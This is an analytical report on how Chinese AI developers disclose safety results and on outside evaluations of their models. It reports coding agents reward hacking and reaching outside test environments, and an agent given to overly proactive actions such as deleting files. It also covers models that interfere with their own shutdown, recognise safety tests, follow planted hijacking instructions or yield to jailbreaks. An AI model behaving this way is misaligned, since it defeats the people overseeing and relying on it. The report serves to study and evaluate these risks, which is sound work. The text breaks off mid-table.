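For everyday programming, the team used senior in-house engineers' reactions to a coding assistant, collecting 535,737 rounds of conversation. After the opening requests, 20 per cent of the reactions were negative and only 3.5 per cent positive, since a satisfied engineer usually just moves on to the next task. The team calls users the most faithful judges of whether an agent has done its job. But users can object only to problems they notice, and a criminal who asked for ransomware would be satisfied with a working version. Rewarding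 an agent for doing what the user wants can therefore make it more honest about its work without making it refuse dangerous requests.

### What agents did during training

Other Chinese developers have the same problem with coding agents. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's researchers report seeing a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments. They turned the cases into training examples for a later stage, prepared and screened the agent's training environments, and audited its behaviour throughout training. They also describe cases from five software projects, comparing what the agent said it intended to do with what it did next. Stated intentions help a monitor, at least until a model learns to stop disclosing them.

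DeepSeek has reported its own measures against reward hacking by agents, which Concordia AI covered in its October 2026 newsletter. The R1 evaluation focused on harmful answers and did not cover reward hacking.

According to Colville's comparison of the developers' 2026 papers, Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all report agents that looked for answers outside the test environment, and DeepSeek and Moonshot report agents that brought down internal systems. No paper reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing an incident in another organisation's systems.

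DeepSeek gives the most detail. Colville considers MiniMax the most opaque, because it has written openly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots but has not said whether its agents try to leave their test environments. Moonshot has described the crashes without mentioning any search for outside answers. A reader who only counted incidents would conclude that DeepSeek has the worst-behaved models, when it may only be the most candid developer. If customers or regulators read the papers that way, other developers will have a reason to disclose less.

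In late September, Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that includes the Qwen team, put Qwen3.8 and rival models by Z.ai, Anthropic and OpenAI through the same test. GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model, tried to get out of the test environment in search of answers more often than any of the others. Alibaba has an interest in a competitor coming last, but it also reported attempts by its own model, which makes the result more credible. The test counted attempts without measuring whether they succeeded, so it shows how the models tend to behave but not how well they can escape.

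### Kimi K3 and the GLM-5 series

Moonshot's launch page for Kimi K3 compares the model with five others in 35 rows of results (Kimi, 2026). The rows cover programming, office and research tasks, reasoning and vision, and none measures safety. The page mentions refusals only in a footnote on how one test handled requests that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the 47-page technical report that followed covers architecture, data, training, serving and evaluation. The report's abstract highlights the same kinds of ability as the launch page (*Kimi K3*, 2026).

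The most useful safety information on the launch page is in its list of limitations, where Moonshot warns of "excessive proactiveness" and attributes it to training that emphasised long and difficult tasks. When Kimi K3 meets a small problem or an unclear instruction, it may make decisions the user did not expect. For example, an agent told to tidy a folder might delete old contracts as clutter.

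Moonshot advises users to write explicit limits into the agent's instructions. This is sensible, but it leaves the user responsible for foreseeing what the agent might do. Moonshot also gives no figure for how often the problem occurs or how well such limits prevent it.

Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026), written with Tsinghua University, opens with a similar comparison on eight tests of agents, reasoning and coding. In one, Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. GLM-5 finished with $4,432, more than any other open model. The score is the final bank balance, so a model that cheated its suppliers could score as well as an honest one. The Qwen team describes this same gap between a measure and the intention behind it.

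In August 2026, Z.ai published results for GLM-5.3 that can serve as dangerous-capability evaluations, although it also used them to advertise the model. It had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks for further safety work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. The model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 per cent. It was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench to Mythos 5's 78.0 per cent, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

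ExploitGym has 869 tasks that require a working attack. With two hours for each attempt, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 29 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216, according to the Z.ai figures in noze's *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai's result more than tripled between two versions released about two months apart, and that change matters more than the ranking. The scores measure ability, not how readily the model would attack a real system if a stranger asked.

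### Z.ai's vulnerability ledger

Z.ai launched a public Security Disclosure Ledger alongside GLM-5.3 to record the vulnerabilities found. On 18 August it listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them rated critical or high. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the findings. The other 2,383 were under embargo, which normally means the finder keeps the details secret while the software's maintainers fix it.

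According to the ledger, the company Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of the findings and a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted 325, together more than two-thirds of the total. Specialists at these organisations may have guided the search or checked the results, so the count is a poor measure of what GLM-5.3 can do by itself.

Colville reports that Z.ai said the ledger listed only vulnerabilities that were already public. This is hard to reconcile with 2,383 findings under embargo, unless Z.ai meant that it gave details only for the public ones and counted the rest.

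Z.ai later removed the ledger in favour of state databases, and Colville concludes from this that even a laboratory that wants to disclose its findings depends on the government to let it. Z.ai may have had other reasons, such as a fear that the ledger would show attackers where to look, but it could have addressed that fear by keeping a page for the 53 disclosed flaws. The switch to state databases makes China's disclosure rules the more likely explanation, although no public order to remove the ledger has emerged.

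While the ledger was online, software maintainers could compare a disclosed entry with their project's records and judge whether the flaw was real and as serious as Z.ai claimed. Researchers could also track how many findings still awaited repair. An entry in a state database may help maintainers just as much, but outsiders cannot use it to check Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.3 unless it names the model that found the flaw.

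## Outside audits of what developers disclose

Developers choose what to write about their own models in technical papers, but two audits from 2026 compare developers against common criteria. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies, three of them Chinese, on their safety practices. In October, SemiAnalysis counted how many Chinese releases had a published safety result. Both audits rely mainly on public documents, so what they show depends heavily on how one interprets a missing document.

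### A count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis looked at models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express lists the companies as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The count therefore leaves out Huawei and all companies from other industries, such as Xiaomi and Meituan.

Researchers collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). They recorded each model's release date and licence, and whether people could download its weights. Then they searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. To count, a result had to be a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model. It could concern harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

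| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the model, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for the model, available only later | 22 | 2.6% |
| Neither a qualifying result nor a complete absence of disclosure | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The 22 and the 13 follow by subtraction. The 13 are presumably releases whose documents mention safety work but give no result that a reader can tie to the model. SemiAnalysis did not count general claims that a company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe. For example, DeepSeek says in a public document about how it trains its models that it runs safety evaluations and attack tests. This may well be true, but a reader can't learn from it how any particular DeepSeek model performed.

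The nine results available by launch matter most for open-weight models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate although the model was eventually withdrawn. Late results are still useful to researchers and to companies choosing a model. DeepSeek's detailed safety evaluation of R1 appeared in Nature eight months after the model's release, which was too late to warn the first users but could still warn new ones.

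### One flagship, many versions

SemiAnalysis also calculated rates for individual companies but warned against using them to rank the companies by safety. Developers name and count their models differently, and the researchers did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions.

Suppose one company releases a model in ten versions and publishes a test result for only the largest, while another releases two models and publishes a result for one. The first company's disclosure rate is 10 per cent and the second's is 50 per cent, although each has published one result and the first may have done the more thorough test. If SemiAnalysis had credited the result to the whole model family, the first company's rate would have been 100 per cent.

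The strict rule makes sense for someone who wants to use a particular version, because a small model can respond differently from the flagship, and compressing a model or training it further can change its refusals. But the rule makes the rate a poor measure of a company's effort, because a company could raise its rate by releasing fewer versions, without running more tests.

The count also gives releases from 2021, before ChatGPT and China's rules on generative AI, the same weight as releases from this year. This could lower the rates of companies such as Baidu that were already releasing models then, but not the rate of Moonshot, which was founded in 2023. A count limited to flagship models from 2026 would better reflect current practice.

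SemiAnalysis also did not apply its method to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so there is no American figure to compare with the 3.6 per cent. The Indian Express notes that all three have published safety reports or model cards for some major launches, but an American company with many small versions and research models could also have a low rate. The count therefore shows that published results are rare in China, but not how much rarer they are than in the United States.

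One of SemiAnalysis's narrower findings is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This claim avoids most of the difficulties above. A single model with all three kinds of test would disprove it, however the company counts its versions. Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 don't disprove it, since they cover only cyber attacks.

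### What a missing result can show

SemiAnalysis says that its finding applies only to the materials it checked and that the companies may have privately tested some of the 813 releases without a disclosure. How likely that is depends on the kind of test.

Chinese developers very likely have unpublished results from tests of content. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that developers have to run and submit "a battery of testing", and that they spend the overwhelming majority of the time on content. A company that has completed the filing for a chatbot should therefore have results on harmful answers and refusals, which it has given to the regulator but not to the public. These are among the results SemiAnalysis was looking for. This reasoning doesn't cover releases that need no filing, such as research models.

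The same inference cannot be made about dangerous capabilities, because Chinese rules do not require anyone to test for them. There is little evidence of private testing, and the report about DeepSeek's unpublished assessment relied on unnamed sources. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer complained that outsiders could not tell whether the company had done any safety testing. It said the model was probably too weak to be dangerous, but argued that developers need to know whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold before they publish its weights.

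The state think tank CAICT has tested Chinese models and found high risks, but ChinAI observes that CAICT has anonymised most of the results it reports. An anonymised test would not count under SemiAnalysis's rule, because readers cannot tell which model failed.

The significance of a missing result also depends on how often companies publish. Suppose developers test half of their models. If they publish results for nine in ten of the models they test, a model without a published result has only a 9 per cent chance of having been tested. If they publish results for one in ten, the chance is 47 per cent, barely below the original 50 per cent. The lack of a safety report for a new flagship would therefore be a warning if the company usually publishes one, but little evidence about its testing if the company rarely does.

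A secret test result does not help a hospital or a software firm decide whether to install a model.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses a broader range of practices than SemiAnalysis does. Its index has 37 indicators in six domains and covers risk assessment, safety benchmarks, governance, preparations for extreme risks and other practices. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and also sent the companies 35 questions.

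Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each expert graded only domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0 points, a C 2.0 and a D- 0.7.

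| Company | Score, July 2026 | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

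The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ for the same score, but its table has a C. Either way, the three leaders are well ahead of every Chinese company. Below them, Z.ai and Alibaba finished above the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, so the ranking does not split simply between China and the West.

The 0.01 difference between Z.ai's and Alibaba's overall scores is not meaningful. If four experts graded a domain, one of them could shift a company's overall score by about that much by changing a single grade from D to D-. The gap of about 0.4 between DeepSeek and the other two is more substantial.

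A company may have received a lower grade than in December without becoming less careful, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported in December that Z.ai had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk, but the July index found no published safety framework at the company and gave it an F for existential safety.

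### Where the Chinese companies lose marks

The domain grades are more informative than the totals.

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Western companies, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F to C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F to B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | F to B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F to D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F to B |
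| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D- to B+ |

Z.ai and Alibaba got their best grades, both C-, on current harms, the domain that depends most on how models perform. Those grades were one step below OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's and above Meta's. Four of the domain's nine indicators are sets of safety benchmarks. The others cover matters such as privacy, watermarks and protection against people who use further training to remove a model's safeguards. The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected. They also credited the company with disclosing its model's tendency to misbehave and properly handling an incident in which an agent acted without permission.

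The comparison is very different for risk assessment, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ and the Chinese companies all failed. This domain covers testing of a company's current flagship model, including dangerous-capability evaluations and outside checks before release. The Future of Life Institute writes that the lowest-scoring companies offered little or no substance to assess. That could mean poor testing or poor disclosure, and the institute says it often cannot tell which. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, which helps those that publish a lot.

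The leaders' C+ is not a high standard either. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a harmful task, on its flagship model. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

A company can score worse for missing evidence than for bad evidence. The reviewers noted a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba who had reported a sexual assault. They knew of no such case at Z.ai or DeepSeek, but both got an F for governance while Alibaba got a D-. Some reviewers saw little to evaluate at the two companies, and others gave weight to the lack of reported incidents. Both views are defensible, since a company with no known complaints may treat its staff well or may suppress their complaints.

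Half of the ten indicators on information sharing measure participation in particular initiatives: reports to a G7 process, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, a statement against building superintelligence and the institute's own survey. Companies that already deal with Western governments can join these more easily, and China is not in the G7. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and was the only one of the three to answer the survey, yet it received the same grade in this domain as Alibaba.

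The index also covers too few Chinese companies to describe the industry or to show whether a developer's size makes a difference. It includes two of the largest developers and one emerging developer, but not Moonshot, ByteDance or Tencent.

### Credit for obeying the law

An index that relies on publications is likely to undervalue companies that report to a regulator instead. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, the Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. It also warned them that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary pledges because the state expects something different from them. The reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires. According to the index, rules on labelling and incident reports, together with voluntary national standards, gave Chinese companies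 stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

The July edition draws a less flattering conclusion from the same rules, saying that each of the three companies' ratings "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". That would make the grades too generous as a measure of the companies' own initiative. The edition also describes leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

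The domain grades partly support this. The Chinese companies scored best on current harms, where the labelling rules and the filing test apply. All three failed on risk assessment, and the institute notes that no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks. Companies that did more than the law required would probably have had more to show on risk assessment.

However, regulation cannot explain why DeepSeek's score is only a little over half of Alibaba's and Z.ai's, since all three companies work under the same national rules. Part of the difference comes from benchmark performance, and part from the dedicated safety teams at Z.ai and Alibaba, for which the reviewers slightly raised their grades on safety frameworks. These are signs of modest company initiative.

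The reason a company labels its images or trains its chatbot to refuse may not matter to a user in Shanghai, but it matters more to someone in Berlin who downloads the weights and depends on the measures the developer takes voluntarily. The reviewers found the least to credit in these voluntary measures.

### What DeepSeek's new policy changes

The finding that DeepSeek has no published safety framework is out of date, because the company published a policy in December, six months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks therefore needs revising, but the same finding about Alibaba and Z.ai is unaffected.

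DeepSeek would probably get a higher grade now, but not a high one. xAI had published a framework with some useful thresholds, and the reviewers still gave it a D, partly because the framework named no one with the authority to make decisions. DeepSeek's policy is better on this point because it gives an ethics committee the power to approve weight releases. But the reviewers also criticised Western frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds and independent audits, and for making promises that depend on what competitors do. DeepSeek's policy has similar weaknesses, including its moving tiers.

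The policy also makes "complete passivity" an unfair description of DeepSeek, because it covers loss of control and sets conditions that Chinese law does not. It may not be enough to change DeepSeek's F for existential safety, since Meta's framework also covers loss of control and Meta got an F too.

DeepSeek's other grades depend more on practice than on policy. The risk assessment domain explicitly excludes promises, so DeepSeek's F there can change only when there are test results to grade. Concordia AI's November evaluation of V4-Pro-0813 provides some, and the model cards DeepSeek has promised could provide more. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and an ethics committee is not a substitute for that.

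DeepSeek might not get a new grade. It had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April 2026, but the institute said it was keeping DeepSeek for one more edition because the company was still investing in research. DeepSeek released V4 after that choice, which may qualify it for the next index. If DeepSeek isn't included, its latest grade will remain the F from July, which was based on evidence from before the policy existed.

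## Tests by Chinese and Singaporean evaluators

A few organisations in China and Singapore test models by running them, which can show things that an audit of documents cannot, such as how a model responds to a request for malware. Several of their results are unfavourable to leading Chinese developers.

*How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear set up to test frontier models. State-backed institutes and a few private groups do the testing instead. China's emerging system relies on developers' legal duties, standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed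 placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

| Evaluator | Background and ties | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry; works with the industry alliance AIIA | Mostly totals and anonymous results |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed; also trains the Intern models | Research papers |
| Concordia AI | Offices in Beijing and Singapore; co-wrote a risk framework that DeepSeek draws on | Results by developer or model |
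| Fangcun AI | Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University | Results for a named DeepSeek model |
| Neo Research | Singapore laboratory that evaluates AI safety | Results for named models |

### CAICT's test of 15 coding models

In July 2025 CAICT released risk ratings for 15 openly available models that write software. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai's GLM family and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI. CAICT rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. It published the full results on 24 November 2025 in a 58-page report on AI safety.

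The order suggests that "controllable" is the mildest class, but the English summaries do not define the classes or give the scores that separate them. The ratings also combine the risk of malfunction, such as faulty code or invented facts, with the risk of misuse, such as writing malware. So a high rating alone does not show that a model is especially useful to criminals.

The underlying test results, as summarised by AI Safety in China, say more about misuse:

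- People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts.
- Of the outputs, 9.5 per cent could cause real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of advanced prompt attacks, such as jailbreaks.
- When testers asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted 53.7 per cent of the time.

The first figure is the most worrying because it concerns people who could not have written the code themselves. A model that produces working code a third of the time helps a professional attacker less than it helps a beginner, who may need only three or four attempts to get code that works.

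CAICT did not say which models received which rating, but at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been medium or high risk, because 11 of the 15 models were and only six came from DeepSeek or Z.ai. The totals give no such minimum for the other two companies. All four of Z.ai's GLM models could have been among the four safest, or all four could have been medium or high risk, so the published results can't be used to compare GLM with DeepSeek.

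The ratings date from July 2025, so they are also a poor guide to current models. Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 showed that hacking ability can change greatly from one version to the next.

### Other results in CAICT's report

The November report also covered models that write out their reasoning before they answer. CAICT and Ant Group tested the full-size version of DeepSeek-R1 and found sensitive material in 6 per cent of its reasoning processes. They called this a new type of content risk. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss this material, and users who can see the reasoning would be exposed to it.

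CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often under attacks designed to elicit it (a 200 per cent increase). This result is harder to interpret because a rise from 1 to 3 per cent would be a much smaller problem than a rise from 20 to 60 per cent. CAICT did not name the model, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

ChinAI also reports a finding by Peking University researchers that a short, harmless-looking question or a string of random characters could make R1 reason without ever stopping. This is a conventional security flaw, because an attacker could use such prompts to tie up a company's servers.

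CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave medium-to-low priority to the risk of losing control of a future, more general AI, because it considered this very severe but unlikely in the near term. It recommended long-term monitoring. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. AI Safety in China called the omission surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had previously stressed those risks in public.

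CAICT noted that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Its coding test partly departs from that pattern because it covers malware, which is a danger in any country.

### A broader benchmark with few results so far

CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests run with the AIIA, dates from April 2024. The first version included questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. Later rounds were narrower. In the last quarter of 2024 CAICT tested 16 models against various attacks, and its update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*.

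Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but later corrected himself because he had missed the coding tests. Concordia AI still considers the published 2025 results narrower than the original plan, since they covered only hallucinations and coding models.

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0. It kept the original subjects (harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications) and added three more:

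- frontier safety, including deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields
- safety in particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport
- the safety of agents and of the platforms they run on

Concordia AI calls this the most comprehensive overhaul of the benchmark so far. It adds frontier risks, which the filing test does not cover, to a state tester's work. However, listing deception as a subject provides no evidence about any model until someone runs the test and reports the scores.

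In its first results for 2026, CAICT found that agents running on a user's own device rarely produced harmful content, but that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For example, an agent on a phone might decline to write an insult but still follow an instruction to send the owner's private photographs to a stranger. This suggests that the filters and training Chinese developers use for chatbots do not automatically make an agent safe.

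CAICT invited companies to register for its next round of tests, planned for June and July 2026, and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. ChinAI highlighted tests of coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones and automated security tools, among others. Concordia AI pointed out that the categories for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks.

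A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register, so the models tested in the round may be safer than those that weren't. If CAICT names the certificate holders but keeps the weak results anonymous, buyers won't learn which companies did badly.

A second body under the industry ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began building its own benchmark in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the filing standard. It will probably resemble the filing test more than CAICT's new frontier section, especially since its six main subjects include content safety, fairness and privacy but not dangerous capabilities.

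ChinAI found in 2025 that two other benchmarks were out of date. SuperCLUE-Safety had last added models in January 2024, and the leaderboard for Flames, a test of a model's values by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, still showed results from 2023. CAICT, by contrast, published new results every quarter.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has since worked on more difficult tests, including PACEbench, which it created with two academic partners. PACEbench measures how well models can attack computer systems under fairly realistic conditions. Seven leading models succeeded at some simple tasks, did much worse on networks of several machines and never got past working cyber defences. The researchers concluded in 2025 that these models did not yet pose a significant real-world threat. This is consistent with CAICT's coding results, because a model can write a harmful program without being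 able to carry out a whole attack. The PACEbench result also predates the rapid gains of 2026.

### How a risk index works

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in 2025, compares models from 15 developers worldwide. It covers cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, the platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score, which measures how well the model's safeguards work. Concordia AI combines the two scores into a risk index, which is higher for models that are more capable or have weaker safeguards.

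One simple way to build such an index is to multiply capability by the share of safety that is missing:

index = capability × (1 − safety ÷ 100)

This formula is an illustration, not Concordia AI's own. If both scores run from 0 to 100, a model that scores 50 for capability and 60 for safety has an index of 50 × (1 − 0.6) = 20. The table shows what happens when a developer replaces that model with a more capable one.

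| Invented model | Capability | Safety | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| New model, same safeguards | 80 | 60 | 32 |
| New model, better safeguards | 80 | 80 | 16 |
| New model after a user removes its safeguards | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The second row resembles a finding in Concordia AI's first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* explains that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Risk can therefore rise even if no developer weakens its safeguards. The last row matters for open-weight models because an index based only on the model as released would understate the danger.

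The first report found that the highest index had risen over the previous year by 31 per cent for cyber attacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in the three misuse areas, while the biology index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply.

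Safeguards varied widely between models. On one set of harmful biological questions, 15 per cent of models refused more than four-fifths, but 35 per cent refused fewer than one-fifth. On another set, 40 per cent of models refused more than four-fifths. Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions, which is a good reason to use several tests. But many of the tests are public, so a developer could train a model to do well on them without making it safer in general.

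In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss-of-control risks had stagnated.

A likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of requests for malware or poisons and teach the model to refuse them, and the filing test already encourages this kind of work. But loss of control often starts with a harmless request. For example, an agent asked to finish a report might switch off a monitoring program to save time, even though it had no reason to refuse the request itself.

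Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. In an update on 12 August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The first report had given increases of 17 to 50 per cent. Some of the larger rise is consistent with models' rapid progress in hacking during 2026. But if Concordia AI introduced harder tests or changed the scale in version 2.0, part of it would come from the change in measurement. Running the same older models through both versions would separate the two effects.

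### Resisting shutdown and recognising tests

Concordia AI also evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 and found that the model interfered with its own shutdown in 40 per cent of runs without the provider's safeguards and in 12 per cent with them. The higher figure is probably more relevant to people who run the downloaded weights themselves without comparable safeguards. The model had only limited abilities to copy itself or deceive people, according to ynet's *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג* (2026). These limits make the finding less alarming for now, but the same tendency would be more dangerous in a more capable model.

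Concordia AI published the results on 25 November 2026, though reports differ on the date. A few days later, ynet described the results as having appeared in recent days, which is consistent with that date. The 0813 in the model's name is not the test date. Reports from October concern Fangcun AI's separate evaluation of V4.1-Flash-1017, which is the source of the 39 per cent figure for a model that disabled shutdown software after a warning.

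The figures of 39 and 40 per cent come from different evaluators and different models, so their closeness does not confirm either number. But two groups found the same kind of problem, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of one test. The Straits Times reported that Fangcun AI also found that V4.1-Flash-1017 was safer than earlier V4 models in several respects but could still break rules during long tasks.

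Results like these are reliable only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 recognised a safety test in 60 per cent of cases, GLM-5.1 in 39 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Fangcun AI also warned that the DeepSeek model it tested often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

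A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would for a customer. A good result for Kimi K2.6 therefore deserves more caution than the same result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A low recognition rate doesn't show that a model is well behaved, since it may just be poor at spotting tests. In June, South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition to nearly the American level within a few months. Results from 2025 are therefore less likely to be distorted in this way, but they describe weaker models.

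### How independent the evaluators are

CAICT's position under the industry ministry gives it access and influence. One of its experts is a deputy chair of TC260's AI safety group, so standards can draw on what CAICT learns from tests. But the ministry also wants Chinese AI companies to grow, and CAICT runs its benchmark with the alliance those companies belong to, so it has reasons to avoid embarrassing them.

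CAICT's results are not obviously too lenient. It rated 11 of 15 models as medium or high risk, which an institute that only wanted to promote the industry probably would not have done. The ties are more likely to affect what CAICT publishes than what it finds. Anonymity may persuade companies to take part, and it gives them time to fix a weakness before their customers hear of it. This is a reasonable argument for hosted models or unreleased products, but a much weaker one for the 15 coding models, because CAICT could have downloaded them without anyone's permission.

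Concordia AI has a different conflict of interest. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation of V4-Pro and borrows from the risk framework that Concordia AI co-wrote. An organisation that hopes developers will adopt its ideas and order more tests has an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Concordia AI's published record shows little sign of favouritism. It reported that DeepSeek's model resisted shutdown, and in its first platform report, two American model families had the most consistent low-risk results.

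Published results may still be a biased sample. Suppose five developers commission tests and each can decide afterwards whether to publish the results. If only the two with good results publish, the public would think the industry safer than it is, even if every published figure is accurate. Developers could prevent this by agreeing before a test starts that the evaluator will publish the results whatever they are, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

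Fangcun AI's evaluation was more independent of the developer. The group says DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing power or special access, and it used the same public API as any customer. As a result, it could not examine DeepSeek's internal records or a version of the model without the company's service-layer safeguards. Outside researchers can run open-weight models without such safeguards, and they can repeat a Chinese evaluator's test without asking the developer or the evaluator for permission.

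## Tests by US, British and other foreign evaluators

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tested leading Chinese models, mostly for their ability to carry out cyber attacks. Both bodies name the models and publish the scores, so their results are easier to compare than CAICT's anonymous ones.

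### The American tests of 2025

In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow such instructions, for example by sending phishing emails.

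CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. The 94 per cent figure therefore applies to a downloaded model, without the risk control system that DeepSeek uses in its hosted service.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In a test of censorship, the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 per cent in English. CAISI published no result on whether Kimi K2 Thinking would refuse to help an attacker.

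The table gives CAISI's main cyber scores, in per cent. The Kimi K3 result comes from a joint test with AISI.

| Chinese model | Test | Score | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
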